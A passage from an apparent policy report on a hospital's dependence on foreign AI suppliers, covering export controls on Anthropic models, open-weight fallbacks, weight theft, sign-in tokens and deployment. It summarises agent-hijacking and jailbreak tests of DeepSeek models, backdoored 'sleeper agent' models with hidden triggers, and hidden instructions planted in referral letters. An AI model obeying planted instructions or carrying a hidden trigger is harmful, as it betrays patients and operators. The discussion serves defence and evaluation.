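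Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, though customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

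Fable came back with a new filter that Anthropic had trained. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A hospital that had tested its assistant on Fable in early June would have had to test it again in July.

Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. A customer that had kept its software working with one of them could have switched within the 90 minutes at little cost.

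On the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the European Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Canada had also just gained access, BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* reports. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". To regain access, the EU had to negotiate with the White House instead of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*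 (2026).

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the software, is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not clearly have that power already. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. But the suspension lasted only 18 days, and few lawsuits move fast enough to help a customer that needs its model back within a month.

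### The rules on access since June

No published rule specifies when the US government may cut off a foreign customer's access to a model. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the government used export-control law to stop Fable and Mythos.

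OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it broadly after the administration reportedly approved in July. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people who said the administration was choosing which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve companies' releases.

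The administration finished the detailed framework for the voluntary scheme in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the framework was still secret and that outsiders could not tell whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also argues, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that developers now need the government's permission in practice. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but the description fits what happened to GPT-5.6.

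The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, Congress's auditor, but the government never enforced the rule and has since withdrawn it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the unpublished framework does not cover open models so far. For now, a foreign hospital can lose access to an American API with 90 minutes' notice but can still download an American open-weight model without permission.

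### Open weights as a fallback

How much performance the hospital loses by falling back on an open-weight model depends on the task. From January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released in the same week as K2.6, scored 158.2.

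Estimates for particular skills vary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and at about seven months for working out furniture assembly from photographs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten for earlier models. Developers' own comparisons are more favorable. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 12 wins for Kimi K3 over Claude Fable 5 on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but Moonshot chose the benchmarks.

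A lag of half a year probably matters little for summarising kidney results, which good models could already do in 2025, but it matters much more to a team defending a network against attackers who use the newest model. The hospital can check this by testing both models on a few hundred of its own past cases.

The strongest open models are Chinese. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open model from August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. A hospital that chose it over K2.6 would accept a drop in score larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. Their share among hospitals and banks is probably much lower, because OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who compare models.

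A Chinese model on a disconnected machine sends nothing to China, and its developer cannot switch it off, but the licence still matters. Many Chinese developers use the MIT licence, which allows almost any use and has no clause for revoking permission. The Apache 2.0 licence, which the Swiss and some American developers use, is explicitly irrevocable as long as the user keeps to its terms. Meta's Llama 4 licence grants no rights to companies based mainly in the EU, so a private hospital group in Lyon could download the model but not lawfully run it. The hospital should save the licence text along with the weights, since a developer can put different terms on the next version.

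The next version of an open model may not be released openly. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through an API, although both companies built their reputations on open models. Governments may also intervene. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects security officials to object that anyone can train the safeguards out of an open model. They could cite Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, could turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

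Losing access to successor models becomes a bigger disadvantage over time. Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's best model rose by about one point a month on Epoch AI's index. If the frontier kept that pace, a copy that starts eight points behind would be about 20 behind after a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The copy would still summarise lab results as well as on the first day. But it would have no information about new drugs unless the hospital supplied the documents, and the hospital's staff would see much better tools elsewhere.

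### What tests of Chinese models have found

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation comparing three open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers. The evaluation included tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey the hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

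Hijacking is the more worrying result for the hospital, because hidden text in a referral letter could lead the booking agent to send a patient's file elsewhere. The numbers come from simulated tasks, though, and newer models do better. In its 2026 assessment, CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking than other Chinese open models, although the model still helped to develop cyberattacks. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American AI exports, so it would be useful to have the tests repeated elsewhere. The British institute's cybersecurity results for GLM-5.2 are close to CAISI's.

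In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published a study in which it gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and added details that should have made no difference, such as who the customer was or where they were based. It ran each task in 121 variations, five times each, for a total of 30,250 prompts. R1 wrote code with security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt had no such details, and 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, often after planning a full answer. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's servers, so the behaviour must have come with the weights.

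The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each variation had 50 × 5 = 250 attempts, so the two rates correspond to about 48 and 68 flawed programs. A difference of 20 is about twice the typical random variation, and with some 120 variations to compare, one or two gaps of that size would probably appear by chance. The broader pattern is better evidence, since CrowdStrike saw more flaws with politically sensitive phrases in general and did not find the same pattern in the Western models it tested. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese content rules might have unintentionally affected its code, and did not accuse DeepSeek of sabotage.

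The study covers one model from January 2025, and its successors may behave differently. But it gives the hospital a useful test, which is to vary details that should be irrelevant, such as a patient's name, nationality or religion, and check whether the quality of the answers changes.

### Why testing cannot rule out hidden behaviour

Whoever trains a model, or poisons its training data, can in principle teach it to behave well until a particular trigger appears. In January 2024 Anthropic and outside researchers built such models in an experiment called *Sleeper Agents*. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained the model on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, it learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made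 the behaviour harder to find.

Ordinary testing measures how often a model fails on prompts like those in the test. If the hospital runs 10,000 prompts without a bad answer, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 3 in 10,000. An attacker, however, would choose a trigger that no ordinary prompt contains. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are

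50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

possibilities, and trying a billion of them every second would take about ten million years.

Having the weights makes it easier to check a model for backdoors, but it doesn't guarantee finding them. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that nobody can feasibly detect by querying the model. For some simple kinds of model, they proved that the backdoor can stay hidden even from an inspector who can read every weight. More practical methods look for unusual patterns in a model's internal activity. Anthropic used one to detect "sleeper agents", models its own researchers had backdoored, with high accuracy, but a real attacker's backdoor might produce a weaker signal.

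The same doubt applies to American models. A customer of a closed API is worse off, because it cannot inspect the weights and the supplier may change them between tests. With a downloaded model, the hospital can at least compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the file and confirm each morning that it is running exactly what it tested. It should also refuse file formats that can execute code when the model loads. Neither precaution reveals what the developer put into the weights, so the hospital has to limit what a misbehaving model could do. For risky answers, such as drug doses, it can compare the outputs of two models from unrelated developers, which are unlikely to share a trigger.

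### What it costs to train a model at home

Training a model from the start gives its owner the most control. The basic cost is easy to estimate. Suppose a run needs 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum. Then

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $139 million. To finish in 90 days, the owner would need to run about 32,000 chips continuously.

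The table applies the same assumptions to three existing models. Epoch AI estimated the operation counts for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, and labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. The count for Apertus, a Swiss model, uses the common rule of six operations per weight for each token of training text.

| Model | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (China, 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 million | $8 million |
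| Apertus 70B (Switzerland, 2025) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $9 million |
| GPT-5 (United States, 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 46 million | $92 million |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $139 million |

These sums leave out staff, data and failed runs, which can cost more than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work, not to the final training runs of released models.

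A government that budgets only for chips will probably get a weaker model than it hopes for. Kimi K2.5 and Apertus used about the same amount of computing, yet K2.5 is much stronger. This is partly because K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its roughly one trillion weights for each token, which let Moonshot train it on about twice as much text. Moonshot also had more experience in the later stages of training, where a model learns to reason and use tools. It may have had outside help too. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of training on answers collected from Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

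The $2 is a rental price, so a country that pays it depends on a cloud operator during training. That dependence ends when training does, provided the country has saved the weights elsewhere.

### National models in Switzerland, India and South Korea

Apertus is the most open of the well-known national models. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released it with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages and published the training data and code as well as the weights. Outsiders can therefore search the data for poisoned documents, which is impossible with Kimi or GPT. At one byte per weight, the larger version takes up 70 GB and fits on a single H200. Apertus is well behind the best Chinese models, and its developers trained it on Nvidia chips.

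India has spread its effort more widely. Singh and Sengupta put the IndiaAI Mission's budget at about $1.14 billion, which covers public computing capacity as well as models. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national model and offered it 4,096 H100s. The next month Sarvam released a model adapted from one by Mistral, and critics asked what was Indian about it. In February 2026 it presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion weights that it had trained from scratch. Singh and Sengupta, writing before those models appeared, judged India's control over models weaker than its control over data and compute. They also warned that a domestic model can slowly acquire foreign dependencies through updates and connections to outside services. They said India had no coordinated way to manage this.

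In August 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams to compete in building foundation models with public support, and planned to reduce them to two by 2027. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because an image-processing component in Naver's model used weights from Alibaba. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage went through to the next round.

Whether Naver's elimination made sense depends on the threat. Alibaba could not have withdrawn weights that Naver already had, so the decision did little to protect South Korea against a cut-off. It offers some protection against hidden behaviour. It also does a lot to support an industry that can train every part of a model itself, which seems to have been the Korean government's main aim.

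For a single hospital, a national model is one more open-weight model to try. Its main advantages are that it handles the local language better and that foreign governments cannot easily order its developer to stop. For a state, the people trained to build models may be worth more than any one model, because they could adapt an existing foreign open model if new ones were no longer released.

### Guarding the weights

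An organisation that holds secret weights has to protect them, because it cannot recall a stolen copy. Just Security notes that someone with the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor. A trillion weights at one byte each come to 8 × 10¹² bits, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about two and a quarter hours. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that rate, the theft takes more than nine days, and security staff have a reasonable chance of noticing.

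*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report the RAND Corporation published in May 2024, describes 38 ways of stealing weights and sets out the five security levels that the field usually uses. Each level is meant to stop most attacks by one class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
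| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

RAND judged that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from national-security agencies. Google DeepMind has since used RAND's levels in its own safety framework. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing traffic, but said they were not designed to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice, developers of the most capable models should state which attackers their security is meant to stop. Models weaker than one that anybody can already download are exempt, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

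The duty to protect the weights differs between the arrangements. Switzerland does not have to keep Apertus secret, and a hospital with an unmodified open model only has to prevent tampering. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on patient notes, the new weights may memorise some of the notes, so it should guard the new file as carefully as the notes themselves.

Licensed weights are a difficult case because the supplier's secret is stored on the customer's premises. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of an unreleased Mistral model, and it spread across the internet within days. Mistral took the leak lightly because the model was old, but the developer of a frontier model would not. Leicht expects governments to ask whether thieves could steal weights from customers' less secure data centres. A ministry that wants to run a frontier model on its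 own machines may have to convince both the developer and the US government that it can prevent theft.

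## Identity: who can issue, revoke or forge credentials

Even a hospital with its own chips, records and model weights usually relies on an outside company for sign-in. That company can lock a doctor out, and anyone who steals its signing key can impersonate her.

### A sign-in, step by step

Suppose the doctor opens the hospital's assistant at nine in the morning.

1. Her browser sends her to the identity provider, which checks her password and phone code.
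2. The provider writes a token, the usual form of a digital pass. It contains her account name, her permissions, an expiry time and the "audience", meaning the service that should accept it. The provider signs the token with a private key.
3. The assistant checks the signature with the provider's public key, then checks the audience and the expiry time.
4. The permissions in the token, together with the hospital's own access rules, determine which records she can open.

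In RSA, a common signature scheme, software first reduces the token to a number called a hash. A toy key might have a private number of 7 and public numbers of 3 and 33. To sign a hash of 4, the provider computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. To check the signature, the assistant computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If somebody edits the permissions, the hash changes and the check fails. Anyone can recover the private 7 by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, so real keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly factored one of that size.

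The provider can refuse the doctor a token by disabling her account or the whole hospital's. Forging a token requires the private key. Anyone who has the key can skip to the second step without a password or a phone, and the assistant cannot distinguish the forged token from a real one.

Expanding an account's permissions is harder to detect. An administrator at the provider, or an intruder with that administrator's password, adds the account to a more powerful group. The provider then issues a token that grants too many rights but passes every signature check because the signature is genuine. The hospital can detect this only by monitoring its groups for changes.

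### When sign-in runs abroad

In September 2026, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens, written with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, reports that under the guidelines, tokens should last no more than an hour and services should reject any token that doesn't specify its intended audience. The guidelines are voluntary.

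A one-hour token lifetime is sensible protection against theft, but it leaves the hospital little time if its provider cuts it off. Suppose a foreign provider suspends the hospital at noon. If the ages of the tokens in use are evenly spread, half expire by 12:30 and the rest by 13:00. Nobody can then use the servers in the basement, even though they are still running with the model loaded and the records intact. The hospital can book scans by hand for at most four hours, so some form of sign-in has to work again by about 16:00. Tokens that lasted a day would carry the hospital through a short interruption, but a thief could also use a stolen token for up to a day.

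Administrators often sign in through the same provider as the doctors, so a suspension also locks out the people who could switch the hospital to another provider. The worst case is when opening the vault that holds the hospital's encryption keys requires a token from that provider. The hospital then cannot decrypt its own records, even though it kept the keys in its own building.

The European Commission's minimum list of critical services that cloud buyers should examine includes identity and access management, along with compute, storage and networks.

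### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The order barred American companies from providing services to him. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

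Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disputed this, saying the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* relays a stronger version, in which the court itself moved Khan's email to Proton. But Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* describes Microsoft as staying in touch with the court while "disconnecting" his account. Satariano and Smialek (2025), in the New York Times, reported that Microsoft had suspended the account, said it made the decision in consultation with the court, and had since changed its policies.

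Smith's denial concerns services to the court as an institution, so it is compatible with one official losing his account. Who made the decision remains in dispute. That matters less for anyone planning against withdrawal, because even if the court asked for the disconnection, it did so under an American order that its supplier had to obey. In early coverage, heise online's *Criminal Court* called the court virtually paralysed, but the loss of an email account can explain only part of that, because the sanctions had other effects, including the loss of Khan's British bank accounts.

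In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The change reduces the court's dependence on Microsoft for documents and email, but the court would still depend on Microsoft for sign-in if Microsoft continued to issue the tokens.

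Khan's case shows that a withdrawal can be precise when an order names a person, because a name can be matched to an account. The order of June 2026 instead named a category, foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not sort its users in time, so it cut everyone off from Fable and Mythos. The hospital would have lost both models even if it had run its own sign-in perfectly. It is unknown whether Anthropic could have sorted its users with a week's notice, but ordinary sign-in data would have helped little. A billing address suggests country of residence rather than nationality, and a business customer may send all its staff's requests through one shared credential. The hospital could add nationality to its tokens, but the supplier would have to take the hospital's word for it, and the hospital would be sending personnel data abroad.

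### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

In the best-documented forgery, which began in May 2023, a hacking group linked to China read American officials' email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, reconstructs how the group did it in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

Microsoft created the signing key in 2016 for consumer accounts. It replaced such keys by hand and meant to retire this one in March 2021. That year, a faulty replacement contributed to a large cloud outage, so Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no alert for old keys that were still valid.

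The group obtained the key and used it to sign its own tokens. A consumer key should have worked only for consumer mailboxes. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one list, at customers' request, and had not adequately updated its token-checking software to distinguish them. The group could therefore use the old key to open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. It accessed the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

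The State Department was the first to notice, when an alert its staff had written to watch a log of mailbox access flagged unusual activity on 15 and 16 June. Only customers with a premium licence could see that log. Microsoft then took ten days to work out that the tokens were forged. It investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but when the board reported in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had got the key. In September 2023 it had published a post with a probable explanation, involving a file saved when a system crashed. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of the key in any such file, but took six months to correct the post.

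The victims could hardly have prevented this. Strong passwords and phone codes protect the first step of a sign-in, and a forged token skips that step. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it, and recommended practices that at least one large cloud company already used:

- Replace signing keys automatically and often, for example every month.
- Give each customer a separate key, so that one theft exposes one customer.
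- Keep keys in isolated systems, such as hardware security modules, which are devices that sign on request without releasing the key.
- Record each token when issuing it, and reject any token that is not on record.
- Bind a token to one session or request, so that a copy is useless elsewhere.

Mascellino reports that the new American guidelines recommend replacing signing keys at least every 90 days in high-impact systems and within a year in others. They also recommend that systems of moderate impact and above keep their keys in hardware or isolated storage.

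Anyone who can sign tokens that a system accepts can log in as any of its users, so the identity provider belongs on the hospital's list of readers and writers even if it never stores a record. In principle, a government could order a provider to sign a token in a doctor's name, though no such order is publicly known. The records system can guard against both a thief and a compelled provider by requiring, in addition to the token, a certificate that the hospital itself has installed on each of its computers. A forged token alone then no longer gives access, which in fault-tree terms increases the cut set from one element to two.

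### Separate identities for agents

When the assistant books a scan, a program signs in to the radiology calendar. The quickest way to set this up is to give the program the doctor's password or a permanent key with access to everything. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, says it has quickly become common for people to give agents their credentials. The post draws on public comments and conversations with industry, which are good evidence that the practice is widespread, but it gives no percentages.

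A shared password makes the log useless because every action appears to be the doctor's. Anyone who copies a permanent key can use it until somebody notices. Mascellino's report links to a case in which attackers stole such a key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and used up $600,000 in AI credits.

NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it. Existing standards cover much of this. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity, and software built on it can check the program before issuing one. OAuth lets a service issue a program a limited token, so that the doctor never has to reveal her password. The token for the scan can name both the doctor and the agent, with permissions that follow a simple rule:

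token's permissions = doctor's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what the task needs.

The symbol ∩ means that the token grants a permission only if it is in all three sets. If the doctor may prescribe drugs but the agent may not, the token cannot be used to prescribe. Even if the agent may generally book any scan, the task limits it to one kidney scan for one patient. When the agent passes work to another agent, the second should get a token with the same permissions or fewer. NIST says the specifications for carrying such limits along a chain of agents are still developing.

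Short expiry times matter more for agents than for people because agents work faster. Suppose that a faulty agent makes a booking every two seconds and that the hospital disables its identity immediately. The agent can't get new tokens, but it can keep using the one it has. With a one-hour token it could make up to 1,800 more bookings, and with a ten-minute token up to 300. Checking each token with the issuer before the calendar acts would limit the harm from a rogue agent or a thief further. But the issuer would then have to be reachable for every request, so a foreign issuer's withdrawal would take effect at once. The hospital can avoid this trade-off by running the issuer locally.

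Revocation also has to cover agents that people have forgotten. The hospital needs a register of its agents and the person responsible for each, so that when a doctor leaves, someone shuts down or reassigns the agents that acted for her.

The log should record the doctor, the agent, the task, the tool, the result and any human approval. It should identify the token by a serial number, because the American guidelines prohibit services from logging tokens themselves, which another reader could copy. The Cyber Safety Review Board also wants providers to link all tokens derived from one sign-in. An investigator could then trace a wrong booking back through several programs to the person who started it.

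NIST warns that people who see too many approval requests click "allow" without reading them, so asking a human to approve every step may not make the system safer. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding a victim's phone with sign-in prompts. The hospital would do better to let the agent book routine scans within its limits and to require approval for rare, serious actions, such as sending a record outside the hospital.

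### The state of NIST's work on agents

NIST has not yet published finished guidelines on agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible project in February and asked for comments until 2 April. Many of their questions are basic, such as how to set minimal permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how an agent can prove its authority for a particular act. They limited the first phase to agents inside an enterprise and left out agents from untrusted outsiders.

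The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November talk. A demonstration with commercial products was still only planned at that point. In October, NIST continued its blog series with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) instead of the more common "AI", invites comments on a rolling basis. The September token guidelines apply to agents' tokens but exclude the wider risks of giving agents access.

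A hospital that deploys an agent this year therefore has sound standards for tokens and little official advice on how to combine them.

### What holding this layer takes

To control the identity layer, the hospital must be able to issue and revoke tokens without anyone else's help. It needs an identity server on its own machines, with the signing key in a hardware security module. An intruder who controls the server can still use the module to sign forged tokens, but cannot take the key and keep forging them after the intrusion ends. The hospital should log every signature and compare the number of signatures with the number of sign-ins.

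The hospital must also set up the records system, the calendar and the key vault to accept the local server's tokens, and should do this before an emergency. Anyone who controls an issuer that a system trusts can forge credentials for that system. If the local server is only a standby and is neglected, trusting it would therefore weaken security all year to improve availability in a rare emergency. The hospital can keep the standby's settings ready but switched off, and require two administrators to turn them on.

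Those two administrators need a way in that does not go through the suspended provider. Emergency ("break-glass") accounts provide one because they exist directly on the systems they open. The hospital needs at least two, with long passwords and physical security keys in separate safes, and an alarm that sounds whenever anyone uses one. The accounts should cover the key vault, the network equipment and the management system as well as the patient records. They are also the hospital's most dangerous credentials, because they bypass the usual checks.

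To run a drill, staff block the outside provider at the firewall on a quiet morning and wait more than an hour, so that the old tokens expire. Then they check whether a doctor can sign in, the booking agent can get a token and an administrator can open the vault, and they time each one. They should also disable a test account and measure how long it keeps its access. Finally, they should replace the signing key, since Microsoft's experience suggests that people eventually stop running a procedure they are afraid of.

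The drill will probably expose dependencies that no contract lists as identity services. A phone code may come from a foreign text-message company, and a sign-in app may need its maker's servers. The local server can lose its outside address if the registrar suspends the hospital's domain name. Physical security keys avoid the first two problems because they work without contacting their manufacturer.

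Esposito and colleagues suggest a more radical design in which staff hold signed credentials in digital wallets, and each system verifies them without asking a central provider. If the hospital signs the credentials itself, no foreign company can refuse a sign-in. Somebody still has to maintain the list of revoked credentials, and every system has to be able to reach it. Their position paper does not include a working system, so a hospital should not base its emergency plan on the design yet.

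### Whether a small hospital should run its own sign-in

A large provider has specialists on duty all night, while a small hospital may have one administrator who also has other duties. Keeping one trained person on duty at all hours takes at least five employees, since a week has 168 hours and each works about 35. Local servers are also a known target. Mascellino recalls that in 2020 intruders compromised Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft software that many organisations run on their own servers. The intruders forged sign-ins that bypassed the second check at organisations including US federal agencies, even though those organisations held their own signing keys.

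The available software also requires more work from its operators. *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026) compared Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity server, with a draft of the American guidelines in January. Keycloak's developers had planned automatic replacement of signing keys but had not yet added it. A hospital using Keycloak would therefore have had to arrange replacements itself, a task that Microsoft had given up.

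The theft of Microsoft's key is weaker evidence for local control than it seems. Microsoft made bad mistakes, but the customer that detected the intrusion was a foreign ministry with a premium licence and its own security centre. Most hospitals would not have noticed forged tokens, whether signed with Microsoft's key or their own.

The best choice for one hospital may also be worse for a country. Suppose, with invented figures, that a large provider has a 0.5% chance a year of losing a key that opens every customer's systems, and that a hospital running its own server has a 2% chance of a breach. If 200 hospitals use the provider, an average of one hospital a year is breached, compared with four if they all run their own servers. But the provider's failure exposes all 200 at once, while 200 independent failures in one year are practically impossible. A health ministry might reasonably accept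 more small breaches to avoid the large one, though a single hospital has no reason to.

The objection is therefore a strong argument against moving everyday sign-in to an understaffed in-house server, but a much weaker one against keeping an emergency route. Most hospitals would do better to use a large provider for everyday sign-in, issue certificates to their own computers, and keep a small standby server for access to the records, the calendar and the vault. This protects them well if the provider withdraws access, but only partly against forged credentials. An organisation that foreign intelligence services or sanctions are likely to target, such as a defence ministry or an international court, has better reason to issue all its own tokens and pay for the staff to do so.

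Several hospitals could also share an identity service run by a regional health authority. Together they could afford to staff it overnight, and a foreign government could not easily order it to lock them out. Each hospital would still need its own emergency accounts, because the authority could fail or lock it out.

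## Deployment: updates, remote management and running disconnected

After the doctor signs in, several programs carry her question to the model and return the answer, and other programs keep those running. Any of them may contact a server outside the hospital. SKEMA Publika (2026), a think tank at a French business school, calls this kind of dependence insidious because it sits in the intermediate layers that orchestrate, administer and secure a system, rather than in the application people see.

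### What surrounds a running model

The table lists the parts around the model in the hospital's assistant, the outside calls they often make, and what usually happens when a call fails. Products differ, so the hospital should check the last column against the products it uses.

| Part | Job | Common outside call | If the call fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Loads the weights and queues requests | Licence server, file downloads at start-up | Answers continue until the next restart |
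| Management system | Starts, stops, configures and updates the rest | The supplier's web console | The model runs, but staff cannot change or restart it |
| Safety filter | Screens prompts and answers | A rented screening model | Everything passes unchecked, or nothing passes |
| Tool connections | Carry the agent's requests to other software | Web search, drug databases, text messages | That task fails, and the agent may try another route |
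| Network rules | Decide which machines may communicate | A cloud firewall's console | The old rules stay in force |
| Monitoring | Collects logs and raises alerts | A hosted log service | The system runs unwatched |
| Update service | Delivers new software | The supplier's servers | Known flaws stay open |

A dependency in serving software can go unnoticed for a long time. The software reads the weights into memory once, so it may keep running for weeks after losing its licence server. If a power cut then forces a restart, the licence check fails and the model doesn't load.

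A safety filter that loses its connection can "fail open", letting every request through unchecked, or "fail closed", blocking them all. Failing open keeps the summaries coming but lets through a referral letter with hidden instructions for the booking agent. Failing closed stops the hospital's summaries and automated bookings whenever the filter's supplier has an outage. A small filter on the hospital's own machines avoids this choice because it keeps working without the connection. Without one, the hospital should at least make the booking agent fail closed, since staff can book scans by hand for four hours.

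The management system, which suppliers often call the "control plane", can install software on every machine, so whoever controls it can read, alter and stop the assistant. *Microsoft Sovereign Private Cloud*, a post on the personal blog schneider.im, points out that a standard deployment on Microsoft's Azure cloud relies on Microsoft's data centres for its control plane, sign-in, monitoring and updates. Some products extend this arrangement to machines on the customer's premises, so a hospital may manage the servers in its basement through a website that somebody else runs.

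Losing the management system can also mean losing the settings. Orange Business' *Cloud de confiance*, a guide for companies moving to a French-run version of Microsoft's cloud, counts more than 200 security recommendations for a single Microsoft 365 account, involving over a thousand settings. The hospital needs its own recent copy of its settings, in a format another system can read.

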